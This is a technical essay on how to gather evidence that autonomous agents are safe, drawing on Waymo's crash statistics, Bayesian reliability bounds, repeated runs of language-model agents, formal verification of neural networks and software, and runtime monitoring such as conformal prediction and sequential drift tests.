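Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure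 people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, at least for deaths and injuries, test-driving alone can't provide sufficient evidence of safety.

### One untested condition

The rule of three covers only the conditions that the tests sampled. An agent's overall failure rate is the sum, over all conditions, of

share of use in the condition × failure rate in the condition

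Suppose the invented hospital has tested an agent on 30,000 cases without a failure, and then 1% of its patients start arriving with an infection that none of the tests included. For all anyone knows, the agent fails every time it meets this infection. The bound on its overall failure rate is now

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

which is 100 times weaker than before. Another 30 million clean tests on the old infections would leave it at about 1%. But 300 clean tests on the new infection would limit the failure rate there to 1%, and the overall rate to about two in 10,000. Reweighting can't replace these tests, because it changes only the shares and can't supply a missing failure rate.

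The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 30,000 cases are 300 patients with 100 small variations each, and the agent responds the same way to all variations of a patient, the hospital has only 300 independent tests and a bound of 1%.

### What Waymo's record supports

The largest public record of an agent working without supervision in a dangerous setting belongs to the robotaxi company Waymo. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The last column below multiplies the miles by the human rate of crashes that cause serious injury or death:

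| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 9 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 32 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 2 |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, and Waymo had about 180. That difference is too large to be luck, and the likely biases in the comparison look too small to explain it. Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police, but without this correction the reduction would still be about 74%. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, points out that newer cars like Waymo's are much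 safer than the average car on the road, which is 12 years old. But Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) analyzed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS got the mileage from Waymo but decided for itself which crashes to count.

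The record on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely satisfy the rule of three. To show that deaths are also 82% lower, Waymo would need about 1.5 billion miles without one. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result and doesn't report deaths separately. It reports about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. This is encouraging, since whatever prevents serious injuries probably prevents many deaths too, but that is an inference about causes rather than a measurement. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) is therefore still right about deaths. For injuries, the data now clearly support the conclusion that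 Waymo is safer than human drivers on the streets where it operates.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because human drivers crash much more often in San Francisco. Waymo's injury crash rate varies far less, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, so it is probably a better guide to the next similar city than the 82% figure. Waymo's website shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta because Waymo had none there, but an average human driver would have a 15% chance of driving the same distance without one.

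None of these cities gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped. The figures also leave out freeways, where Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistical comparison.

New software is a harder problem, because Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. By that strict standard, Waymo would have to start counting miles from zero after every update, which seems excessive if the update only changes how the car parks. But an update to how the car detects pedestrians could make most of the old miles irrelevant to pedestrian safety.

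Waymo's fleet can drive 5 million miles within weeks. At its usual rate, a new release would have about three injury crashes over that distance. If the update had made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, there would be about 19, and the company would notice. If it had doubled the crash rate, there would be about seven, which could still be chance. Crashes in operation can therefore quickly reveal a disastrous update but not a moderately harmful one. Waymo says it evaluates every release before using it and treats the crash record as a check on that process, which is a reasonable use of pooled data.

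### Looking for failures instead of waiting

Most miles are uneventful, so testers can learn faster by creating difficult situations. In scenario simulation, they write or record a situation, such as a cyclist swerving around a parked van, and run the agent through many variations of it. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the drivers' place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

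Such results don't give a failure rate, because difficult situations are much more common in the simulator than on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one trip in 100,000, and the car fails to stop for one in 50 of these pedestrians. That is one failure in 5 million trips, so a random simulation of a million trips would probably contain none. If testers make a pedestrian step out on half of 10,000 simulated trips, they will see about 100 failures. They have made the event 50,000 times as common as it really is, so each failure counts as only 1/50,000 of one:

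100 × 1/50,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 5 million

The testers learned from 10,000 trips what would otherwise have taken many millions. But to do this, they had to know how often pedestrians step out in real traffic. If pedestrians step out ten times as often near a school, the testers' estimate of the failure rate on that street is ten times too low.

Adaptive stress testing uses a search algorithm to find situations that testers haven't thought of. The algorithm controls things that the agent doesn't, such as pedestrians' movements and sensor noise. It earns a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the events leading up to it are likely. Engineers have used this method on software that prevents aircraft collisions. It is good at finding faults, but its tests aren't a random sample of use, so testers can't apply the rule of three to 30,000 searches that find no failure as if they were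 clean tests.

Fault injection means breaking part of the system on purpose, for example by disconnecting a camera or making a database return an error. It shows what the agent does when another part of the system fails. To estimate a failure rate from the results, testers also need field records of how often such faults occur.

### What the wrong simulator hides

All of these methods depend on the simulator modeling causes correctly. Suppose a car's camera and radar each fail on 1% of trips. If the simulator treats these failures as unrelated, both sensors will fail on one simulated trip in 10,000. But if heavy snow causes both failures, both sensors will fail on one real trip in 100. A stress test might still find the double failure, but the testers would think it 100 times rarer than it is.

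Some driving simulators replay recorded traffic, so the other drivers don't react to what the simulated car does. Such simulators can't show whether the driver behind would react in time if the car braked for no reason. This is a serious gap because rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

A simulator that was fitted to the invented hospital's records but left out severity would make the same mistake as the agent that read only the totals. It would recommend withholding the drug, no matter how many patients it simulated.

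Even labelling a past decision as right or wrong can require a simulator. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that makes a car brake. The absence of a crash afterwards doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to work out what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, and their answer depends on their model of the other drivers.

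The most direct way to check a simulator is to intervene in the real system and see whether the simulator predicted the result. For example, engineers can brake one car hard in front of another on a test track. Comparing the simulator only with recorded traffic would repeat the mistake of relying on observation alone.

### Counting what you already know

A car with a simple, well-verified emergency braking system deserves more trust at the start than one without it, but the rule of three treats them alike. Bayesian methods can account for the difference. They start from a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before testing, and update it with the results. But nobody has such detailed beliefs about a new system, and when there are very few failures to learn from, the details an assessor makes up can determine the estimate.

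Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The method then considers every prior that fits these beliefs and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. If the claim is that the failure rate is at most p, a rate higher than ε, then after n miles without a failure the confidence in the claim is at least

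θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the initial confidence in the goal. In this worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses the goal is only just too dangerous for the claim. These two cars are the hardest to tell apart by driving them.

Take the human death rate as p and a goal 100 times lower. To reach 95% confidence in the claim, the company then needs:

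| Initial confidence in the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 477 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Good evidence from design and verification can therefore reduce the driving needed by 200 million miles. But an assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no miles at all, so the starting confidence needs a credible basis. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating it, somewhat cautiously, from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults. Hardly any such history exists for language-model agents, so their assessors should start with low confidence.

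With 90% initial confidence, a single death also raises the number of miles the company must drive from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than some physical limit, such as one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre can always burst. After one death, the worst-case prior puts the good car at this limit, where a death would be extremely unlikely, so the death counts heavily against the car being good.

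For a new software version or a new city, Zhao and colleagues add a belief about how the new failure rate relates to the old one. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that an update made nothing worse. The miles driven before the update then count as evidence, but how much they count depends on a judgement about what the update changed.

Even careful calculations can be wrong when failure records are vague. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a monitor that makes two false alarms and misses two hazards in 50,000 decisions. If the log records only that four failures occurred, nobody can tell how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who tries to use such a log conservatively can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, which is a good reason to record the type of every failure from the first day.

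A company can also limit the harm while it still has little evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues that starts with a small deployment that exposes few people, then uses each period of safe operation to justify expanding the deployment.

### Language-model agents and repeated runs

A language-model agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail at the same task on the next. If it has a 90% chance of succeeding on each run, it has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Running each task once can't distinguish this agent from one that always succeeds at 90% of tasks and always fails at the rest. The difference matters because a hospital can avoid giving the second agent the tasks it fails, whereas the first agent might fail at any task.

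Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA, which has 165 general research tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They ran every task five times, and repeated the tests with reworded instructions, changed data formats, and faults injected with a probability of 20%. Their twelve metrics fall into four dimensions:

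| Dimension | Metrics | What they measure | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4 | Whether repeated runs have the same results, steps and costs | Little improvement |
| Robustness | 3 | Whether accuracy survives faults, new formats and rewording | Most models handle faults and formats well, but many still stumble on rewording |
| Predictability | 3 | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Confidence is more accurate on average, but on GAIA it is no better at singling out failures |
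| Safety | 2 | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | Fewer violations |

Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score, which averages the first three dimensions, rose only a little. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

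The metric for whether an agent repeats its successes and failures is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in three out of five runs on every task scores 0.04, while an agent with the same accuracy that always succeeds at 60% of the tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the metric means little without the accuracy. Five runs per task are also very few, since an agent whose success depended on a coin toss would score 0.2 on average instead of zero.

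The evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy has limitations. Most models already score close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, which leaves the overall score less room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one software setup per benchmark and that another language model judged the safety violations. They corrected an error in the consistency calculation that readers had found in an earlier version. They argue that capability ensures reliability only when accuracy is nearly perfect, which it wasn't for these models. The study doesn't cover the stronger models released since mid-2026, so the gap may have narrowed.

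The small size of the benchmarks is a bigger limitation for high-stakes uses. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because the other 24 contained errors. An agent that passed all 26 could still have a failure rate of 11%, and one that passed all 165 GAIA tasks could have a rate of 1.8%. Tests of this size can compare agents, but they can't show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 cases.

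Evidence about these agents also goes out of date quickly. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that developers should retest every part affected by any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, found that of 262 papers on validating agents, 105 were mainly about behaviour and only 14 were mainly about whether the evidence stays valid over time.

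Adding a second agent as a checker may help less than expected. If each agent misses 1% of dangerous prescriptions and their misses are independent, both would miss only one in 10,000. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. In the worst case, both agents would miss the same prescriptions, and the pair would still miss 1%.

Testers with a limited budget have to choose between trying more cases and running each case more times. With 1,000 runs, they could try 1,000 different cases once each, and seeing no failures would put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. Or they could try 200 cases five times each, which would show whether failures recur on the same cases. But if the agent behaves the same way every time, the upper bound after no failures would rise to 1.5%. A hospital could spend most of its budget on different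 cases, then rerun the ones where the agent failed and a random sample of those where it succeeded.

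## Proving properties of a learned system

A system can pass a thousand tests and still fail in a case they didn't cover. Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds in every case within a stated range, including untested ones. The proof is about a mathematical description of the system, so it guarantees the property only if that description is accurate and the stated conditions are met. For an agent, the hardest part to describe is usually what its actions do.

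### Checking every input at once

A trained neural network is a long calculation with fixed numbers, so its properties can be proved like those of any formula. A program called a verifier does this. It takes an input region, which gives a range for each input, and an output property, such as a limit the output must never exceed. It tries to prove that every input in the region satisfies the property or to find one that doesn't.

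Take an invented network that slows a car as it drifts from the middle of its lane. The input x is the drift in metres, with negative numbers for drift to the left. The network has two neurons, each of which replaces negative values with zero:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

braking = a + b

The property to prove is that braking never exceeds 1.5 m/s² when the drift is at most one metre in either direction. Testing individual values of x cannot prove this, because infinitely many would always remain untested.

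Bound propagation pushes the whole range through the network at once. If x is between −1 and 1, then a is between 0 and 1, and so is b, so their sum is between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the property, because 2 is more than 1.5, but it doesn't disprove it either. The bound is loose because the method bounds a and b separately, even though they depend on the same x and can't both be large.

Splitting the region fixes this. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and braking is at most 1. If x is zero or less, a is 0 and braking is also at most 1. The two halves cover every case, so the property holds. Bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a number also works. In this region, a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x, so braking is at most 1.

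Most of the best verifiers bound neurons with lines where the bounds are tight enough and split into cases where they aren't. Splitting is the slow part, because each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases.

### How large a network can be

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest contest between tools that verify neural networks. It had 3,618 problems, each with a time limit. A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, since a false proof is much worse than no proof.

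Most of the networks had between a few thousand and a few million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. The largest, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million, but the contest included only 18 problems about it, and the tools couldn't necessarily solve them. Large language models are thousands of times bigger than VGG16.

The properties also tend to be narrower for large networks. In a typical image problem, the property to prove is that the label stays the same if every pixel in one picture changes by a tiny amount. A proof of this for one photograph of a No Entry sign doesn't cover a photograph of another sign, or of the same sign in fog.

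Rounding causes a further problem because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. An output very close to the limit can fall on either side of it depending on the software. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version to make such cases reproducible, but say that this doesn't settle which answer is right. A developer who needs braking to stay below 1.5 can avoid most of this problem by proving that it stays below a slightly lower limit.

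### The aircraft networks

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had calculated the best advice for a vast number of situations, but the resulting table took up about two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. They therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, which together take up about three megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

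In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved several properties of these networks. For example, they showed that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, most of the networks never advise "clear of conflict". They also found inputs that violated one expected property and that random testing could easily have missed. Some of their proofs took more than a day. In the 2026 competition, the 186 problems about these networks had an average time limit of under two minutes.

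These proofs cover the network's advice but don't show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. A network that never outputs "clear of conflict" could still advise a turn in the wrong direction. To prove that two aircraft stay apart, engineers also need to know how each one moves after the advice and whether anyone follows it.

### Following the consequences

Reachability analysis includes those consequences. It starts with every state the system might be in, works out every action the controller might take and every result those actions might have, and repeats this for each time step. If no dangerous state appears, the system is safe over those time steps, provided the model is right.

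Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 45 metres from a stopped lorry, and its controller brakes fully. The engineers assume that full braking slows the car by between 5 and 6 m/s²:

| Time | Possible speeds (m/s) | Possible distances to the lorry (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 45 |
| 1 second | 14 to 15 | 27.5 to 28 |
| 2 seconds | 8 to 10 | 15 to 17 |
| 3 seconds | 2 to 5 | 7.5 to 12 |
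| 4 seconds | 0 | 5 to 11.7 |

One property to prove might be that a car always stops at least five metres short of an obstacle. If a neural network controls the car, the verification tool must also bound the commands the network could give at each step. Each bound is slightly too wide, and the excess carries over into the next step, so the bounds can eventually grow too wide to prove the property.

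Now suppose the road is wet and full braking slows the car by only 4 m/s². The car needs 50 metres to stop, and it hits the lorry at more than 6 m/s. The proof's reasoning is still valid, but it relies on a braking rate that the car can't reach on a wet road.

The figure of 5 to 6 m/s² is a claim about an intervention, do(brake fully). Ordinary driving records can give the wrong figure for the same reason that the invented hospital's records did. Drivers who see ice slow down early and brake gently, so most of the hard braking in the records happened on dry roads. The road surface is a confounder that makes hard braking look more effective than it would be on all roads. To get the right figure, engineers have to brake hard on surfaces they choose, or record the surface and adjust for it.

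### Proving some parts and testing others

A worst-case proof is often impossible because sensors sometimes fail. Probabilistic verification instead tries to show that the property holds with at least a certain probability, given how often different conditions occur. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) does this with contracts that state what each component may assume and what it must then guarantee. Engineers can prove one contract, test another and take a third from a manufacturer, and the software calculates what follows for the whole system.

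Their main example is a simulated car that must keep its distance from the car ahead. It has three distance sensors and uses the median of their readings. The radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no such guarantee. When both conditions hold, the median is accurate whatever the camera's reading is. If the camera's reading lies between the other two, it is the median, and it must be accurate because the other two are. Otherwise, the median is the radar's or the laser's reading.

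This proof covers 35% of the simulated cases, so all the testing can focus on the other 65%. Vin and colleagues also proved that a filter after the main controller always brakes fully when the car seems too close. After eight hours of simulation, they showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system without the sensor guarantees gave a lower bound of 91.55%. On a simulated drone, the method raised the lower bound from 99.61% to 99.81%, which halves the upper bound on the failure rate.

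When two parts must both work, the tool combines their results cautiously. If one meets its contract with probability at least p₁ and the other with at least p₂, both do so with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

The braking example assumes that full braking slows the car by a stated amount at least 99% of the time. No amount of testing elsewhere can therefore raise the overall figure above 99%.

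That assumption is also the main causal claim in the argument, and nobody proved or tested it. Vin and colleagues reasonably say that separate tests could supply the evidence for it, but a company would have to run them. The simulated results also apply only to the simulator. Even at 94.59%, the car could get too close in about one case in 18, which is far too often for a real road. The example is a good demonstration of how to combine evidence, and its method also has the practical benefit that a new camera wouldn't invalidate the proof about the filter.

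### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the car by hand, which took a long time. For the drone, the AI model Claude wrote them in a few minutes. Nobody has to trust Claude for this to be useful. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, well-tested program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs.

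Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger project, with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned these tests into theorems about all inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. Random testing could never cover all of these inputs, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

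The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that it also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. By comparison, an earlier proof about one small operating system kernel, seL4, took around 20 person-years.

The guarantee covers only programs that do one thing at a time, running on models of a RISC-V processor and Linux. A library could still return a wrong answer without crashing, or fail when another program uses it in a way the tests didn't.

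### Why software is easier than a road

Engineers design a processor to follow a written specification of what every instruction does. That specification is in effect a causal model, and manufacturers work hard to make each chip match it. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, calls the x86 design used in most PCs notably harder to model than RISC-V, but reports a proof about a complete x86 program.

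Actual behaviour can depart from the specification even here. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses the same memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip, which no instruction is supposed to cause. But such departures are rare, and engineers treat them as faults to fix.

No specification describes how a cyclist reacts to a horn or how next month's bacteria in a hospital ward will react to a drug. Researchers have to estimate these effects, which can change. The property to be proved is also harder to state, because "the car drives considerately" lacks the exact meaning of "the program doesn't crash". In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that now that AI has made proofs easy to produce, the difficult part is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their company sells verification services, but the argument fits the evidence,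 and it applies even more strongly outside software.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs to AI systems that act in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This world model is separate from any world model inside the agent, so engineers can inspect it.

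One objection to these guarantees is that nobody can write an accurate world model for an open setting. A hospital ward contains staff, visitors, bacteria and software, and a guarantee may be false if the model behind it omits something important. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) give some support to this objection in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They note that the link between what sensors detect and the concepts in a model is often incomplete in open settings, and that better perception alone can't remove the resulting uncertainty.

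Defenders reply that the model can be incomplete or inexact. Where knowledge is poor, it can give a range of possible effects, and the proof then has to hold for the whole range. This answers the objection in principle, but if the range is wide, it may be impossible to prove anything useful. Suppose the invented hospital wants to prove that its agent causes at most one avoidable death per 100 patients. As long as nobody knows how common the resistant strain is, treating everyone and treating only the mild cases could each cause five per 100, so the hospital can't prove its claim for either policy.

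If a lab shows that at most 30% of severe infections are resistant, at least 54% of treated severe patients will survive, compared with 50% without the drug. One line of arithmetic then proves that treating everyone is the best policy, but nearly all the work is in establishing the 30% limit in the lab. The proposal therefore looks most promising where people built the surroundings themselves, such as in a chip or a fenced-off warehouse, and least promising where nobody knows what effects actions will have.

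### Choosing what to prove

In an agent built on a large language model, the best component to verify is usually one outside the model. Zheng and colleagues recommend concentrating proofs on parts whose correctness engineers can specify and check independently. At the hospital, this could be a small program that every prescription has to pass through. The hospital could prove that the program never releases a dose above the limit, a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, or an order that no doctor has approved. The proof would hold however badly the agent reasoned, though it wouldn't show that the drug works.

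The property should relate to a hazard, and a useless system should fail it. A dose limit alone is not enough, because an agent that withholds the drug from everyone never exceeds it. In their drone example, Vin and colleagues require the drone to keep a minimum distance from the wall and floor, and also to move closer whenever it is far enough away, so a drone that hovers in one place forever would break the contract.

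The assumptions then need evidence. It helps to calculate how wrong an assumption can be before the conclusion fails. The car in the braking example stops within 45 metres if full braking slows it by at least 20²/(2 × 45), or about 4.4 m/s². Engineers can test the brakes on wet roads, with worn tyres and with a full load to see whether the deceleration falls below that.

They can also compare a formal description with the system it describes. As part of the same Anthropic project, Claude wrote a program that runs a subset of the Python language, along with a proof that the program follows a formal description of Python. The proof couldn't show that the description was right, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both Claude's version of Python and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results matched 99.95% of the time, and that the differences were known edge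 cases. A hospital can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, so it would have to compare its model's predictions with the results of trials.

### When the conditions lapse

A proof stops applying when its conditions no longer hold, usually without any visible sign. If the simulated car moved to a snowier city, its laser would be within its conditions less often. The proof about the median would remain true but cover fewer trips, and the 94.59% would no longer apply because it depends on the old mix of weather. This is an input shift, which engineers can handle with a new calculation and perhaps more tests. If the brakes wore out, the mix of trips could stay the same while the assumption about braking became false. Such a change is a mechanism shift, and the argument fails until someone measures the brakes again.

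A contract is a statement that if certain assumptions hold, a guarantee holds too. In formal logic, such a statement counts as true whenever the assumptions are false, so a car that crashes in a snowstorm hasn't broken a contract that assumes clear weather. A report that a car met its contract on every trip could therefore be true even if the car crashed on several of them.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. A buyer should ask exactly which property was proved, what assumptions the proof relies on, in what share of real use those assumptions held, and who will notice if one stops being true during use.

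## Monitoring in operation and falling back safely

Nobody at the invented hospital will notice that an assumption has failed unless something checks it during use. A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback, a simpler and safer way of carrying on. Some monitors check only the agent's inputs, while others also check what happens after it acts. Input-only monitors can react sooner, but they miss some of the most dangerous changes.

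### Inputs unlike the training data

A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores how strange each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One common type measures how far the input's features lie from those of the training examples. Features are the numbers the network calculates from an input just before it answers. Another type treats low confidence in the network's answer as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

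Detectors based on distance from familiar data and detectors based on the network's uncertainty can both fail badly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training hadn't required it to separate dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. Given a random dog and a random familiar image, a distance-based detector would rate the dog as stranger only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Uncertainty is also a poor sign that an input is unfamiliar. A network may be uncertain about a familiar scan because it fits two diseases equally well, and it may confidently classify a disease absent from its training data as one it was trained on. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data didn't solve the problem.

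These detectors can still catch obvious changes, such as a blocked camera, but their overall scores can be misleading. In tests on *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million images from industrial settings, methods with good overall scores still let many foreign objects through when allowed to reject only 1% of normal items. Buyers should therefore ask how much a detector catches at a false-alarm rate they can tolerate. *RAPT* (2026) sets that rate at 0.5% of episodes for simulated humanoid robots. At that rate, its monitor's detection rate was 34 percentage points higher than the best rival's, a bigger lead than the overall scores suggested. Speed matters too, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) advises developers to decide, before choosing a detector, whether they care most about ranking, false alarms or delay.

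### Prediction sets with a known miss rate

Conformal prediction turns a single prediction into a set of answers that should contain the truth a chosen share of the time. Suppose the hospital's agent predicts how many days each patient will take to recover. The hospital takes 99 past patients who weren't in the training data and calculates the agent's error for each one. It sorts the errors and finds that the 90th smallest, q, is three days. For a new patient, the prediction set is

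{ y : |prediction − y| ≤ q }

If the agent predicts eight days, the set runs from five to 11 days. It has a 90% chance of containing the true number of days, because the new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. This holds for any prediction method, however poor, but only if new patients resemble the 99 old ones. The 90% is an average across patients, so the chance could be 98% for mild cases and 82% for severe ones.

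Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, extended the method to changing conditions. Their version adjusts the miss rate α that it aims for after each outcome:

new α = old α + γ × (0.10 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the truth fell outside the set and 0 if it fell inside. With γ = 0.005, the value they used, each miss lowers α by 0.0045, which widens later sets, and each success raises α by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate at 10%.

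Gibbs and Candès prove that this works however the data change, but the guarantee takes effect slowly. With these settings, the miss rate is certain to be within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 1.8 points after 10,000. A ward that admits 20 patients a week would need almost a year to reach 1,000 cases. In practice, the method usually adapts much faster than this worst case. In two simulated settings, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) achieved 90.5% and 90.3% coverage against a target of 90%, with narrower sets than competing methods.

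Adapting can make the prediction sets too large to be useful, however. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. With ordinary prediction sets, coverage (the share of sets that contain the correct answer) fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77 on another. On one of the worst tasks, the adaptive method restored 72 points of coverage, but its sets then contained between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible answers.

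Standard tests for changed inputs raised an alarm on all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal barely predicted how much coverage would fall. The model's reliance on a single feature, which Lee could measure before deployment, was a better warning sign. It had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage, though it worked well only for one family of models.

### Testing for drift by betting

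If an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is run every day on fresh data, it has a 99% chance of raising at least one false alarm within 100 days, even if nothing changes. Sequential tests are better suited to daily monitoring because they limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, do this with a betting game. The monitor starts with one unit of play money. After each outcome, it calculates p, the share of earlier cases that surprised the model at least as much as this one. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bet that p will be small multiplies the money by

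1.5 − p

A surprising case with p = 0.1 multiplies the monitor's money by 1.4, and an unsurprising one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. When nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so betting makes no profit on average. The monitor raises an alarm if the money reaches 100 units, and the chance of this ever happening without a change is at most 1%. If every case after a change had p = 0.1, the alarm would come after 14 cases.

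Real changes are less obvious, and on three datasets the average delay in detecting them was between 115 and 192 cases. A method that tracked the model's errors directly, with the same limit on false alarms, took between 475 and 813 cases.

Prinster and colleagues also run a second monitor that tracks only inputs. In their simulated example, a model predicts sepsis risk. When slightly more young patients arrive, the input monitor detects the change, while the main monitor reweights its data and raises no alarm. When a new strain makes sepsis more severe in children, only the main monitor raises an alarm. Comparing the two monitors helps distinguish an input shift from a mechanism shift. But the main monitor tests only whether predictions remain accurate, not whether the agent's actions still help patients.

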